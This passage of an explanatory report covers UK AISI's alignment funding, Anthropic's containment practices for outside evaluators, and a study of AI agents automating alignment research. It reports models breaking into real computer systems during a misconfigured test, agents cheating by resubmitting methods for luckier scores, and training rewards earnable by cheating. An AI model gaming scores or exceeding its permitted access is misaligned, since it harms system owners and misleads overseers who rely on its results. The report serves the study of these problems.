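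Outside organisations test some unreleased models, and Anthropic has given a common set of practices to those testing models with reduced cyber safeguards. These evaluators should normally cut the test environment off from the internet, confirm that each task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits and watch it in real time. Anthropic introduced the practices after a misconfigured outside test let its models break into real computer systems. The practices standardise how evaluators contain a model, but don't require them to ask the same question or measure the answer in the same way.

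### Sixty funded projects

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, its international fund, in July 2025. The fund welcomed applicants who were "just beginning to explore" the subject, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. It drew more than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners shared about £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

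In one project, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Like the aerosol scientists, the economists and the Stanford team are the more promising kind of newcomer because they bring methods they already know.

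This is a portfolio in the loose sense that it contains many different projects. Slaoui's team spread its vaccine candidates across technologies so that one flaw would not make them all fail. AISI's stated criteria apply to each proposal separately and don't include whether projects might fail for the same reason, though its reviewers may have considered this. The fund also has no equivalent of a vaccine efficacy trial to show which projects deserve much more money.

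The UK government announced the awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* on 20 February 2026, about seven months after the launch. That is near the fast end of the NIH's usual range but far slower than Fast Grants, although AISI's grants were more than twice as large on average.

The sums are small by the standards of pandemic research, but not for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. It adds that another British agency, ARIA, had committed £59 million to a single programme, Safeguarded AI.

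### Automated researchers

AI systems may soon add far more labour to the field than any fund can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one of ten problems at a time. The problems included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and used the scores to plan the next attempt. Each run lasted up to 48 hours.

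The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark they had never seen and to larger models. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for reducing seven of the failures from 28 people, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at or with Anthropic, say this is not a direct comparison. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. This was a serious handicap because a method scored zero overall unless it improved every one of the three to five benchmarks for a problem, and only the agents could see which benchmark had failed and fix the method.

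The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

### Pivots and herding among machines

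Chen and colleagues did not test whether automated researchers would avoid the pivot penalty, so any answer is an inference. If the penalty comes mainly from missing expertise, an agent that can read a new literature in hours should face a smaller penalty than a person. In a single trial on sycophancy, the agents closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score with a literature review and 21% without one, which suggests that the reading helped. But all ten problems already had papers and benchmarks, and the agents would have much less to read about a failure that nobody had seen before.

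Herding seems to be the greater risk. About 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, as did 95% of those for power-seeking, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the dominant literature. This similarity did not obviously lower the scores, and on two other problems the agents changed approach when something else worked better. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose more novel methods, the results in a separate audit were much better for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy.

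Copies of one model may be poor at correcting one another where no benchmark exists. In the information cascade described earlier, each team's hint was right two-thirds of the time, and a hundred teams could almost always find the right drug by comparing hints. A hundred copies of one model might all have the same hint. Comparing hints would then not help, and all the copies would be wrong a third of the time. Real copies would differ somewhat, since they can try different things, but extra copies would add less independent judgement than extra people.

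*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automating alignment research could make developers confident in an unsafe model, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks on which its models practise and earn rewards, faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, including rewards that a model could earn by cheating. In some cases, automated monitors had flagged a faulty environment, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm.
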